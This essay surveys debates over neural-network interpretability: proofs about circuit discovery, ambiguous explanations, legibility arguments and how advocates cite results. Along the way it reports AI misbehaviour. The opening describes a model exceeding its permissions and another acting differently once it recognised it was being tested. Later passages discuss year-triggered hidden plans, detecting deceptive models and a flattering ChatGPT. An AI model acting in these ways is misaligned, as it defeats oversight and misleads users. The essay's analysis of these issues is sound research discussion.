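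OpenAI's main public evidence that Astra is better behaved comes from observing the model's actions. After the Hugging Face attack, the company built a test of whether a model exceeds its permissions when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in production, attacked something outside its authorised target 48 percent of the time, and Astra never did. But Sonnet 4.5 also had a perfect score on its honeypots until researchers suppressed its awareness of being tested. OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's system card that test awareness limits what its alignment evaluations can show. A steering experiment like Anthropic's would be one way to find out how much that awareness affects Astra's results.

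## Proofs and arguments about how far understanding can go

Experiments on a few chosen networks can't show what is possible for neural networks in general, so theorists have tried to find out with proofs. Their results are narrower than the permanence claim, which says that no feasible amount of research will make such networks understandable, though some seem at first to support it. The comparison claim says that other ways of building capable AI would have been more transparent. It depends on systems nobody has built, so people have mostly debated it with arguments rather than proofs.

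### The cost of finding the smallest circuit

People usually look for small circuits, because someone has to read them. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2024), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computation this search takes in multi-layer perceptrons, which are networks made of layers of simple neurons, without attention. They define a circuit as a set of neurons that gives the same output as the whole network when the other neurons are deleted.

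In the local version of the problem, the circuit has to match the network on one particular input. Deciding whether such a circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete. This means a computer can check a proposed circuit quickly, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. A network of 100 neurons has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible circuits, and trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years.

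In the global version, the circuit has to match the network on every input. This problem is harder still (it is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ), because even checking one proposed circuit may require trying every input. 100 yes-or-no inputs have as many combinations as 100 neurons have possible circuits. Accepting a circuit close to the smallest doesn't make the problem easier in general. Many versions stay hard even when particular features of the network or the circuit are small.

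Some more modest searches are feasible. Adolfi and colleagues proved that a computer can quickly find a quasi-minimal circuit, which is a circuit that works and has at least one essential neuron, though others may be unnecessary. The computer can delete neurons one at a time until the output changes, then restore the last one. With 100 neurons, that takes at most 100 runs of the network.

The hardness results concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete, then no method solves every instance quickly, assuming P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe. But the instances people meet may still be easy. These proofs use artificial networks built to encode another hard problem, and training may rarely produce networks like them. Finding the best weights for a neural network is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet developers train useful networks every day. An explanation also doesn't have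 to be the smallest possible. Nobody has shown that the 26 attention heads Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small are the minimum, and their account would be just as informative if 25 were enough.

Still, these replies show only that trained networks might be easy to explain. Researchers who use shortcuts have no guarantee that the circuit they find is the right one or close to the smallest, so some are developing methods that come with proofs, as in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026). The worst case may also be more likely when training penalises whatever an interpretability tool detects. As Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin*, this penalty favours bad plans that the tool misses, so developers could end up selecting for networks that are hard to explain.

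### Two explanations of four neurons

In 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues showed that a circuit that passes researchers' tests may not be the only one that does. They trained networks on logical functions, using networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. They defined an explanation as an algorithm together with its location in the network. Researchers can find the location first and then interpret it, or start with an algorithm and look for a place where it fits. Each approach produced several explanations for the same network.

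A network of four neurons is enough to show the problem. It has two inputs, A and B, each 0 or 1, and has to answer yes when exactly one of them is 1. Its neurons compute

- n₁ = max(0, A − B)
- n₂ = max(0, B − A)
- n₃ = max(0, A + B)
- n₄ = max(0, A + B − 1)

and it answers yes if n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2n₄ is more than 0.5.

| A | B | n₁ + n₂ | n₃ − 2n₄ | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
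| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Two researchers each find a circuit that reproduces all four of the network's correct answers, but they reach different conclusions about how the network works. One deletes n₃ and n₄ and concludes that the network looks for A without B or B without A. The other deletes n₁ and n₂ and concludes that the network checks whether at least one input is on and then rules out the case where both are.

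The completeness test that Wang and colleagues used on GPT-2 would expose this mistake. If the first researcher removes n₁ and n₂, nothing is left of the proposed circuit, but the full network still works because it does the job twice.

Settling what a neuron means is harder. Suppose the network contained only n₃ and n₄. Since n₃ can be 0, 1 or 2, it could be a count of the inputs that are on, from which the network subtracts 2 when both are on. Or it could be a yes-or-no signal that at least one input is on, where 1 and 2 both mean yes. Activation patching can't distinguish these readings, because they predict the same answer whichever input the inserted value comes from. Their predictions differ if someone sets n₃ to 3, a value that no input produces, while n₄ is 1. The count reading then predicts a yes, because 3 − 2 = 1, and the other reading predicts a no.

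The ambiguity is harmless here because the readings agree on every possible input. In a large model, researchers can test only a sample of prompts, and two explanations that agree on all of them may differ on an untested prompt that matters. For example, Lieberum and colleagues' account of how a model answers multiple-choice questions only partly held up when they changed the answer letters. Having more than one possible explanation doesn't rule out understanding a network, but it makes success on familiar prompts weak evidence for any one of them.

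### Explanations that fit any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a more extreme result about causal abstraction, a common framework for testing explanations. A researcher proposes an algorithm with named intermediate variables, then looks for an alignment map, a reversible function that rearranges a layer's activations so that each variable has its own portion. To test the map, the researcher replaces one variable's portion with its value from another input, converts the result back into activations and runs the rest of the network. The score is how often the network then gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

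Most researchers allow only linear maps, which amounts to assuming that features are directions in the activations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter and colleagues proved that without any restriction, every algorithm for a task fits every network perfectly, on five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be numbered in a list, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so no information about the input is lost.
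- At every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The result arises because, if a layer preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough map can calculate the algorithm's variables itself. After a swap, it can then produce whatever activations make the network give the predicted answer. The researcher therefore credits the network with computation that the map performs.

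The team considers the assumptions reasonable but admits that the second and third sometimes fail. The theorem guarantees that a perfect map exists, but not that it can be learned from a limited number of examples, so the team tried to learn one. They used Pythia, a family of small open language models, and the name-completion task that Wang and colleagues had studied. The proposed algorithm's only variable was whether the giver was the first or second person named. With a neural network as the map, swaps in models with random weights gave the predicted answer 100 percent of the time. The method had therefore attributed the algorithm to untrained models that could not do the task.

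Two other findings by Sutter and colleagues make the problem look more manageable. A learned map scored badly on names that had not appeared in its training data, so testing on new material can catch at least some false explanations. Linear maps came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, and their scores roughly tracked the model's ability to do the task, as they should in a good test. The researchers took this as a hint that the model does store the variable linearly, but they couldn't justify the intuition formally, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy.

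They call the remaining problem a dilemma. Linear methods can miss information that a network stores nonlinearly, and several studies have found such cases. More flexible methods might find this information but could also invent it. Sparse autoencoders and linear probes are less likely to invent information because they look for directions. The theorem is a greater concern when a large language model interprets the activations, as in activation oracles, because that model is powerful enough to produce an explanation that doesn't come from the activations.

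To support the claim that neural networks will always stay opaque, a proof would have to show that large trained networks have no short explanation. Adolfi and colleagues' theorems are about how much computation it takes to find a small circuit, and such a circuit could exist even if it is hard to find. The problem Sutter and colleagues identify is that a network has too many explanations.

### Building systems to be legible

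None of this shows whether another kind of AI would be easier to understand. In a 2025 LessWrong discussion about what Yudkowsky meant by "inscrutable", one participant defended the claim that it would be, citing an engineering rule of thumb that people make complex things secure by restricting how they build them, not by building them without restrictions and securing them later. For example, proving that a program is safe can be fairly easy if its programmer wrote it with that in mind, but very hard for a program downloaded from the internet.

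The participant's example was the Collatz conjecture. It concerns a procedure that starts with any positive whole number, halves it if it is even, otherwise triples it and adds one, and then repeats. From 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Mathematicians believe that every starting number eventually reaches 1, but despite great effort nobody has proved it. The argument is that if mathematicians can't settle such a simple rule, they can't expect to prove much about 175 billion numbers produced by training, and should use methods that never produce such puzzles. The example is a good argument against relying on proofs about arbitrary programs. But it also shows that legible rules aren't enough, because a child can follow every step of the Collatz procedure and still nobody has proved that it always reaches 1.

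Others in the discussion proposed that only some parts of an AI need to be legible. Its knowledge of the world could be too vast for anyone to read, as long as people understood how it formed beliefs and chose actions, and what it was trying to achieve. They could then prove theorems about those parts and draw conclusions about the whole system. A critic answered that GPT-3 already had a simple, legible learning algorithm, and that the hard part was predicting what the algorithm would produce. Legible goals raise a further difficulty, because a goal of protecting people has to refer to people, so someone would need to find the concept of a person in the part that nobody can read.

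Complexity theory offers some support for the comparison claim. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló et al., 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about single decisions for several kinds of model. One question is what smallest change to an input would reverse the decision, which a rejected mortgage applicant would want to know. A computer can answer this quickly for a decision tree, but the same problem is NP-complete for a multi-layer perceptron.

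However, the computation needed depends on a model's size, and a tree that does the same job as a network may be far larger. Quick methods for trees are little use if the tree is too large to build. For example, a neural network with about 30 neurons can decide whether an odd number of 30 switches are on, but a decision tree needs more than a billion end points, one for every combination of switch positions.

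### Labels and matrices

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argued that systems based on logic or probability only look transparent. His example was a standard textbook diagram in which the season affects rain and sprinkler use, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram seems easy to understand, but the program that uses it would run identically if someone replaced the words with random strings. The same mathematics could describe how room temperature and exercise affect a person's sleep.

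Wentworth takes interpretability to mean connecting a model's internal parts to things in the world, for example by finding a neuron that responds to trees. The label "tree" beside a node in a diagram doesn't establish such a connection, and checking whether the node really tracks trees is as hard as it would be for a neuron. He even thought it might be lucky that neural networks were overtaking other approaches, because nobody could wrongly believe they understood one.

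His argument works best against systems that learn their own structure from data, since these come without labels, but it is less convincing as a general claim. A later reviewer of the post agreed with its main point but thought the title too strong. A probabilistic model that needs 5 unlabelled parameters for a problem is obviously easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000, but if they need a trillion and a quadrillion, neither is intelligible and the difference hardly matters. Muehlhauser's 2013 question about 100,000 rules was a milder form of the same doubt.

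A researcher in probabilistic programming replied to such doubts that missing names are only part of the problem. If designers restrict a learning program to structures that make sense to people, its results have a readable form even before anyone names the parts. The researcher also pointed to game engines and Pixar's rendering software, which programmers can understand and extend even though they are too complex for any one person to grasp. But people wrote this software, and the researcher admitted that programs that could learn something similar from data are in their infancy.

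In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn went further than Wentworth. The writer accepted that the raw numbers in a trained network are unintelligible but thought a better alternative was probably impossible. 1a3orn argued that matrix multiplication in regular steps is by far the easiest to study of the known ways to build general intelligence. A brain, by contrast, has no global clock and no readable memory. On this view, the difficulty comes mostly from the world the network has learned about, and any system that learned as much would be as hard to follow.

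That last idea implies that two models of the same text should be about equally hard to understand if they predict it equally well, which we can partly test. Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers were a counterexample, since their circuits were much smaller than those of ordinary models with the same ability. But these transformers need a lot of computing power, which fits a weaker version of 1a3orn's view, that models can be made legible but only with more computing power than developers are willing to use.

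Some people in the 2025 discussion thought history had already settled whether capable AI could be legible. AI programmers in the 1980s hoped to write knowledge down as definitions and rules, but from the 1990s, systems that weighed large amounts of numerical evidence outperformed theirs. One participant argued that a system that has to combine thousands of uncertain clues will end up as something like a large matrix, so inscrutability was always inevitable. Another objected that it was not inevitable, because if legible AI works worse but is less likely to kill everyone, people could agree to use it anyway. The historical record is good evidence about which methods perform best, but researchers were competing on performance, and few tried to find out how capable a system could be while remaining legible.

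### What Legg's theorem covers

One participant believed that full understanding had been proven impossible. In their view, Shane Legg had shown that a program must be as complex as the sequences it can predict, so an AI that understood a complicated world would have to be too complicated for people to understand.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, written before he co-founded DeepMind, considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next symbol. A program learns to predict a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes on it. The complexity of a sequence, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that does the same job. Legg proved that if a predictor p can learn every sequence of complexity n or less, then

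K(p) > n − c,

where c is a constant that doesn't depend on n. The theorem holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data.

The proof constructs, for any predictor, a contrary program that computes the predictor's next guess and outputs the opposite. If the predictor guesses 0 first and then always repeats the last symbol, the contrary program produces 1, 0, 1, 0, ..., and every guess is wrong. The contrary program is the predictor plus a few extra instructions, so the sequence it generates is at most slightly more complex than the predictor. Every simple predictor therefore fails on some simple sequence, and a predictor that can learn every sequence up to a high complexity must itself be complex.

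The participant's version leaves out the word "every". Legg also proved that simple programs can learn sequences far more complex than themselves. For instance, a sequence that repeats the same million random digits forever has a complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it. Some individual sequences can be learned only by a complex predictor, but they are practically impossible to compute. A single short predictor will learn any sequence for which some program produces the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps once n is large enough.

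This short predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 symbols, it would have to run about 2.5 × 10³⁰ programs, each for that many steps. Real systems have to be fast, so they may need to be more complex than the theorem requires, and Legg notes that a version of his result holds for complexity measures that count computing time. But that version also concerns predicting every sequence up to a given level of difficulty, which no useful AI has to do.

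A more basic mismatch is that Legg's theorem concerns a predictor's complexity before it has seen any data, whereas people who complain of inscrutable matrices mean what a network has learned. The complexity in the theorem consists of information the predictor could not have learned by observation. The theorem puts no limit on how readable what a network learns can be. If it applied to anything in modern AI, it would be the learning algorithm, which is short and well understood.

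Another result in Legg's paper bears more directly on MIRI's old hope of proving things about AI. In any consistent formal system, once n is large enough, nobody can prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity n or less, even if it does. Legg estimates that this begins at an n of around 1,000. The theorem is a serious obstacle to proving that a learner is extremely general, but it doesn't prevent the proofs that someone concerned with safety would want, such as a proof that a program never takes a certain action.

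A simpler argument supports the participant's conclusion. A system that knows a billion unrelated facts has to store them somehow, so its full description will be long whatever its design, and no person could hold all of it in mind. Nobody can hold a large library in mind either, but people can still use one because they can find and read the page they need. The comparison claim raises the question of whether a capable AI could store its knowledge in a form that lets people do the same, and answering that would take a working system.

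## How each side cites the same results

Few politicians read interpretability papers. They hear about the results from advocates, such as investors who oppose regulation or researchers who warn that nobody understands what AI companies are building. Advocates on both sides often cite the same experiments.

### The claim that the problem was solved

In 2023, after President Biden issued an executive order on AI, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wrote to him with its objections. The firm noted that supporters of safety guidelines often call AI models black boxes because the logic behind their conclusions is not transparent. It then said that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue" and that this secured "the integrity of open-source code models", but it didn't say what the advancements were.

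According to the website of If Anyone Builds It, the signatories included Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Meta, the programmer John Carmack and the economist Tyler Cowen. The Press Herald also names the heads of the AI companies Replit and Mistral and of the e-commerce company Shopify. Andreessen Horowitz later repeated the claim to a UK House of Lords committee in its *written evidence on Large Language Models*.

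Martin Casado, a general partner at the firm, took the claim to the US Senate in December. In *Written Statement of Martin Casado* (2023), he argued that open-source software is safer because thousands of people can search every line for flaws. He dealt with the black-box objection in one sentence, writing that recent advances "have now solved this problem". His open-source argument works for programs that people write, but when a company releases a model's weights, more people can read the numbers without knowing what they mean.

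Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, said almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was false. He added that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Casado later acknowledged, when pressed, that the claim wasn't true. Carmack said he "hadn't proofread" the letter, and that the claim was "clearly incorrect, but I don't care much about that issue". As far as Yudkowsky and Soares know, neither the firm nor any signatory has corrected the record with either government.

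Some people thought AI companies shared the blame. In a 2024 forum discussion, one participant argued that claims such as "sparse autoencoders produce interpretable features for large models" contribute to the public's misconceptions. Another replied that the investors were at fault, because Anthropic's researchers had been clear about how much work remained. The dates favour the second view, since Anthropic published its results on a commercial model in May 2024, months after the letter. In 2023 it had a feature dictionary for a model with one layer of 512 neurons, which nobody could reasonably mistake for a solution.

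Interpretability researchers don't consider the problem solved. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) sets out what remains to be done, and its more than twenty contributors include people from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In later policy recommendations, Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) credits open-source models with "providing transparency". That claim is more defensible if it means only that outsiders can inspect the weights.

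### Networks as white boxes

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a more careful case in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control". Steven Byrnes, a researcher who is much more pessimistic, writes in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1 percent. Belrose and Pope call neural networks white boxes because a network is a computer program, and its developers can analyse and change any part of it at almost no cost.

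Their argument doesn't require anyone to understand the network. Gradient descent adjusts every weight directly, which nobody can do to the connections in a human brain. If a network had a secret plan that made it worse at its task, training would tend to dismantle the plan, even if nobody noticed it. Belrose says the argument would apply to AI systems very different from today's language models, as long as developers keep using this kind of direct optimisation.

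The argument is weaker for a plan that has no effect during training. The basic update rule is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope,

where the slope is the change in error per unit change in the weight. Suppose a weight matters only when the prompt gives the year as 2024, and every training example gives it as 2023. The slope is then zero, so the rule leaves the weight alone. Real training is messier, since the same weight usually serves several purposes and many developers also apply a general pressure towards smaller weights. But direct access to the weights is no guarantee that training will remove something it never tests. Byrnes similarly points out that a person can harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it, and without their brain overwriting it.

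Another critic compared how little effort it takes to analyse a network to walking past a bin that contains a suitcase full of money. Anyone could take it for free, but only someone who knows it is there will. The comparison is fair for deliberate editing, because a person has to know which weights to change.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Nanda gave an example of how editing a model can mislead researchers. In one experiment, a model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome also gave train directions to Rome, so the edit seemed to have replaced one fact with another. But if the model stores facts like a database, the edit may have left the Paris record in place and added stronger records for Rome. Later work found a sign of this. When a prompt mentioned the Eiffel Tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born, the model answered "Rome". Whether an edit replaces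 a fact or only suppresses it matters if a developer wants to remove dangerous knowledge before releasing a model, because someone with the weights can undo a suppression more easily than they can recreate missing knowledge.

Goodfire, which has a commercial interest in the idea, also treats precise editing as a capability researchers have yet to develop. It cites a version of ChatGPT that flattered users too much. OpenAI's expert testers had noticed before release that something felt "off", and Goodfire thinks better tools might have let them find the cause.

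Belrose and her critics agree on more than the phrase "white box" suggests. One participant in the debate observed that everyone, including Belrose, accepts that explaining intuitively why a language model gave one answer and not another might take decades of work. They disagree about whether this matters for safety. Belrose later found that SAEs trained on the same model can overlap very little. This makes inspection look harder but hardly affects her argument, which relies on training rather than inspection.

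### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Dario Amodei thinks people need to see inside AI systems. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, he announced that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He compared the eventual tool to an MRI scan, which a doctor can use to diagnose a disease and then check whether treatment is working.

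Amodei accepts much of what the pessimists say. He writes that AI as a whole is "further ahead than our efforts at interpretability" and that the two are in a race. He also says that opacity keeps lenders from using AI for mortgage assessments, because the law requires them to explain their decisions. Bostrom and Yudkowsky had used a mortgage algorithm to illustrate the same problem more than a decade earlier.

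Amodei's dates also weaken the optimistic case. He would "bet strongly" that interpretability will reliably diagnose problems in even very advanced AI within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. But he also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. He hoped that restricting chip exports to China would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of that time for interpretability. If that AI arrived at the end of 2027, even a two-year delay would end before April 2030, the earliest date in his interpretability forecast. Amodei gives 2026 or 2027 only as the earliest possibility for powerful AI, but his case for hope depends on it arriving later.

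Some of his evidence is also weaker than it sounds. He writes that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but only about 12 million of the entries in the largest dictionary were live. He estimates that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, of which 30 million would be at most 3 percent and 12 million at most 1.2 percent. He also cites the auditing game, in which teams used interpretability tools successfully, but the winning teams had the training data too.

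In October 2026 the published evidence is still well short of the 2027 goal of reliably detecting most problems. Meeting it requires methods that find problems investigators haven't been told about. Most audits of the hardest models in *AuditBench* failed, with or without internal tools. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, credits current methods with substantial progress but finds that they "rarely connect understanding to action". Anthropic now examines model internals before releases and has found useful evidence about whether its models recognise tests. That is some progress towards the goal, but investigators who find several problems still don't know what share of the total they have found.

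### A billion dollars and a thousand-foot mountain

Yudkowsky and Soares are more enthusiastic about interpretability than their reputation suggests, and call themselves fans of the field on the website of If Anyone Builds It. They say they told a major philanthropic foundation about a decade earlier to spend a billion dollars on it, if the foundation could work out how. They thought interpretability would be easier to expand than their own research, because established scientists could do it and a funder could tell good work from bad. They would still recommend it. This is strong evidence that they don't hold the permanence claim, since they would be unlikely to recommend spending a billion dollars on research they thought could never succeed.

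They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1 percent as many people and 0.01 percent as much funding as the work of making AI more capable. This makes it hard to tell how much of the slow progress is due to the difficulty of the problem. They also guess that the field has come between a five-thousandth and a fiftieth of the way. If progress were proportional to funding, which it rarely is, a hundredfold increase could make up the shortfall at the higher estimate in as much time as the field has already had. At the lower estimate, the field would still fall short by a factor of fifty. Their range is therefore too wide to show whether philanthropists might solve the problem or could make only a small difference.

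One of the most impressive results they had seen by December 2024 came from Transluce, an independent research lab. At the time, people were sharing a question that language models often got wrong: is 9.9 or 9.11 bigger? Transluce recorded which texts most strongly activated each neuron in a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, and trained another AI to summarise the results in English. When the model answered that 9.11 was bigger, the researchers looked up the most active neurons, especially on the word "bigger". Some of the strongest were associated with the 9/11 attacks, dates or Bible verses. Verse 9:11 comes after verse 9:9, and 11 September after 9 September. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and Bible verses, the model gave the right answer.

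Yudkowsky applauded hard at the end of the demonstration. He had never seen anyone find an influence inside a language model and remove it to fix a mistake. He also thought that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program, and that it brought nobody closer to explaining how language models can talk like people. He and Soares compare it to climbing one foot up a thousand-foot mountain.

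An optimist could describe this demonstration just as accurately as diagnosing and repairing a fault in a model that nobody had designed to be interpretable. The experiment shows only that the suppressed neurons affected the one answer that was corrected. Confirming that the model was confusing decimals with verses requires testing other numbers and suppressing random neurons for comparison. Because of superposition, suppressing a neuron can also have effects that can't be predicted from its label.

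### Whether "no idea" is true

Yudkowsky's public statements are often blunter than this. In 2023 a LessWrong commenter complained that Yudkowsky kept saying people have "literally no idea" what happens inside AI systems, although researchers had published partial explanations of several networks. The commenter thought Yudkowsky must know about these explanations, and that leaving them out cast doubt on his willingness to change his mind.

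Others defended the phrase. One couldn't think of any technology that people had built and understood less. Another pointed out that Yudkowsky hadn't said interpretability has made no progress, which is a different claim from saying that people still don't know how large networks do what they do. This defender proposed testing whether anyone could write by hand the algorithms that these models have learned, and said that nobody alive could.

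A critic answered that the test was too strict, because someone can know a lot about a video game, and even modify it, without being able to make one. The critic accused Yudkowsky's defenders of treating partial knowledge as no knowledge. But researchers had already passed the defender's test in a few cases, such as the curve detectors that Olah's team wrote by hand. Nobody has yet been able to do this for a whole language model.

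"No idea" was literally false in 2023, but it was a reasonable rough description of what people knew about how language models produce most of their answers. Some of Yudkowsky's defenders preferred the blunt version because someone who seldom reaches a wide audience needs a clear message. *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* makes a similar case, estimating that a message to the public can be about five words long and suggesting "Powerful AIs Are Black Boxes".

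In a footnote, *Most People Don't Realize We Have No Idea How Our AIs Work* acknowledges some interpretability research but maintains that, by default, looking at a network tells people little more than watching a brain with neuroimaging, which shows activity but leaves the thoughts unexplained. Amodei uses almost the same comparison for what he hopes to achieve, an MRI for AI, but he sees a brain scan as a way to find out what is wrong with a patient.

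### Results that both sides expected

People who expect different futures can expect the same experimental results. Suppose an optimist thinks there is a 60 percent chance that researchers will be able to tell if the first dangerous AI is deceiving people, and a pessimist thinks there is a 5 percent chance. All the numbers in this example are invented.

A team then explains another circuit in a small model. Both people think this had a 95 percent chance of happening if researchers will succeed in the end, and a 90 percent chance if they won't. Bayes' rule gives

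odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the result if they will succeed ÷ chance if they won't).

The result multiplies each person's odds by 0.95 ÷ 0.90, or about 1.06. The optimist's odds rise from 1.5 to 1.58, or from 60 to 61 percent, and the pessimist's odds barely change either.

Suppose investigators prove from a released model's internals alone that it has been deceiving its users, and company records later confirm it. Both people had given this a 30 percent chance of happening by a certain date if researchers eventually succeed, but only a 3 percent chance if they don't. The result therefore multiplies each person's odds that researchers will succeed by 10.

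| | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60% | 5% |
| After another small circuit | 61% | 5.3% |
| After a confirmed detection | 94% | 34% |
| If the date passes without one | 52% | 3.7% |

If a confirmed detection would support the optimist's view, the lack of one, as in the last row, must count at least slightly against it.

Most published findings are closer to the small circuit. Yudkowsky predicted in 2021 that the field would produce interesting visualised patterns, so he can accept every new circuit without changing his mind. The optimists expected circuits too. Another circuit therefore doesn't refute Yudkowsky, nor does another unexplained model refute the optimists, because each side had already allowed for the result cited against it.

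The two sides may also disagree about how informative a result is. In the 2023 dispute, one of Yudkowsky's defenders said that he doesn't expect findings about weak systems to carry over to much stronger ones, so he can reasonably learn less from them than his critics do. This position is coherent, but if nothing about current models bears on future ones, then failures on current models can't support pessimism either, and no evidence could change anyone's mind before the dangerous systems exist.

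### Standards that move

The camps agree on most of the findings but want different kinds of understanding. In remarks paraphrased on LessWrong, Soares cited Nanda's explanation of how a network does modular addition as an example of a level of understanding that is possible but that people lack for language models. An optimist could use the same result to argue that neural networks are understandable. Both uses are legitimate, because the optimist compares the result with total ignorance and Soares compares it with what engineers know about systems they design.

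Nanda's standard is now much lower than Soares's. He told Wiblin that finding deceptive AI with medium reliability would be "incredibly helpful", as one of several imperfect safeguards. Wiblin pointed out that even if researchers understood 90 percent of a model, the deception could be in the rest. Nanda doesn't think any area of safety research can remove that doubt. He also rejects the idea that people can't trust "inscrutable" matrices until they have interpreted them. Many of the people who quote his rebuttal of Andreessen Horowitz disagree with him on this.

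The optimists have lowered their standard over time. Nanda once hoped to reverse-engineer networks completely. By July 2025 he thought the most ambitious version of this was probably dead, and described his change of view as going from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". His team at Google DeepMind then changed its strategy. Amodei's essay makes a similar shift, from a scan that would "fully reveal the inner workings" of a model to a 2027 goal of detecting most problems. Both men state their new aims openly, and it is reasonable to revise a plan that proves harder than expected. But success at the new aim wouldn't show that the old one was achievable.

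Pessimists have adopted a stricter standard for understanding a network. In their mortgage example, Bostrom and Yudkowsky asked whether anyone could find out why an algorithm rejects certain applicants. Marks and his colleagues later did something similar for their classifier that relied on gender. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares instead used the standard of Deep Blue, whose engineers could fully explain what every number meant. They can fairly reply that they were answering a broader question, whether experts understand modern AI. However, an investigator could discover that a model is lying without knowing what every number in it means, so failing to meet the Deep Blue standard doesn't show that interpretability is useless for safety.

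Yudkowsky's most important test, whether anyone can tell if an AI is plotting against people, has stayed the same since 2021. It is much harder to hold him to the guess he and Soares make about how far the field has come, because they give no unit of progress. The Transluce demonstration impressed Yudkowsky more than almost anything else in the field, but readers can't work out how much it should have changed that guess.
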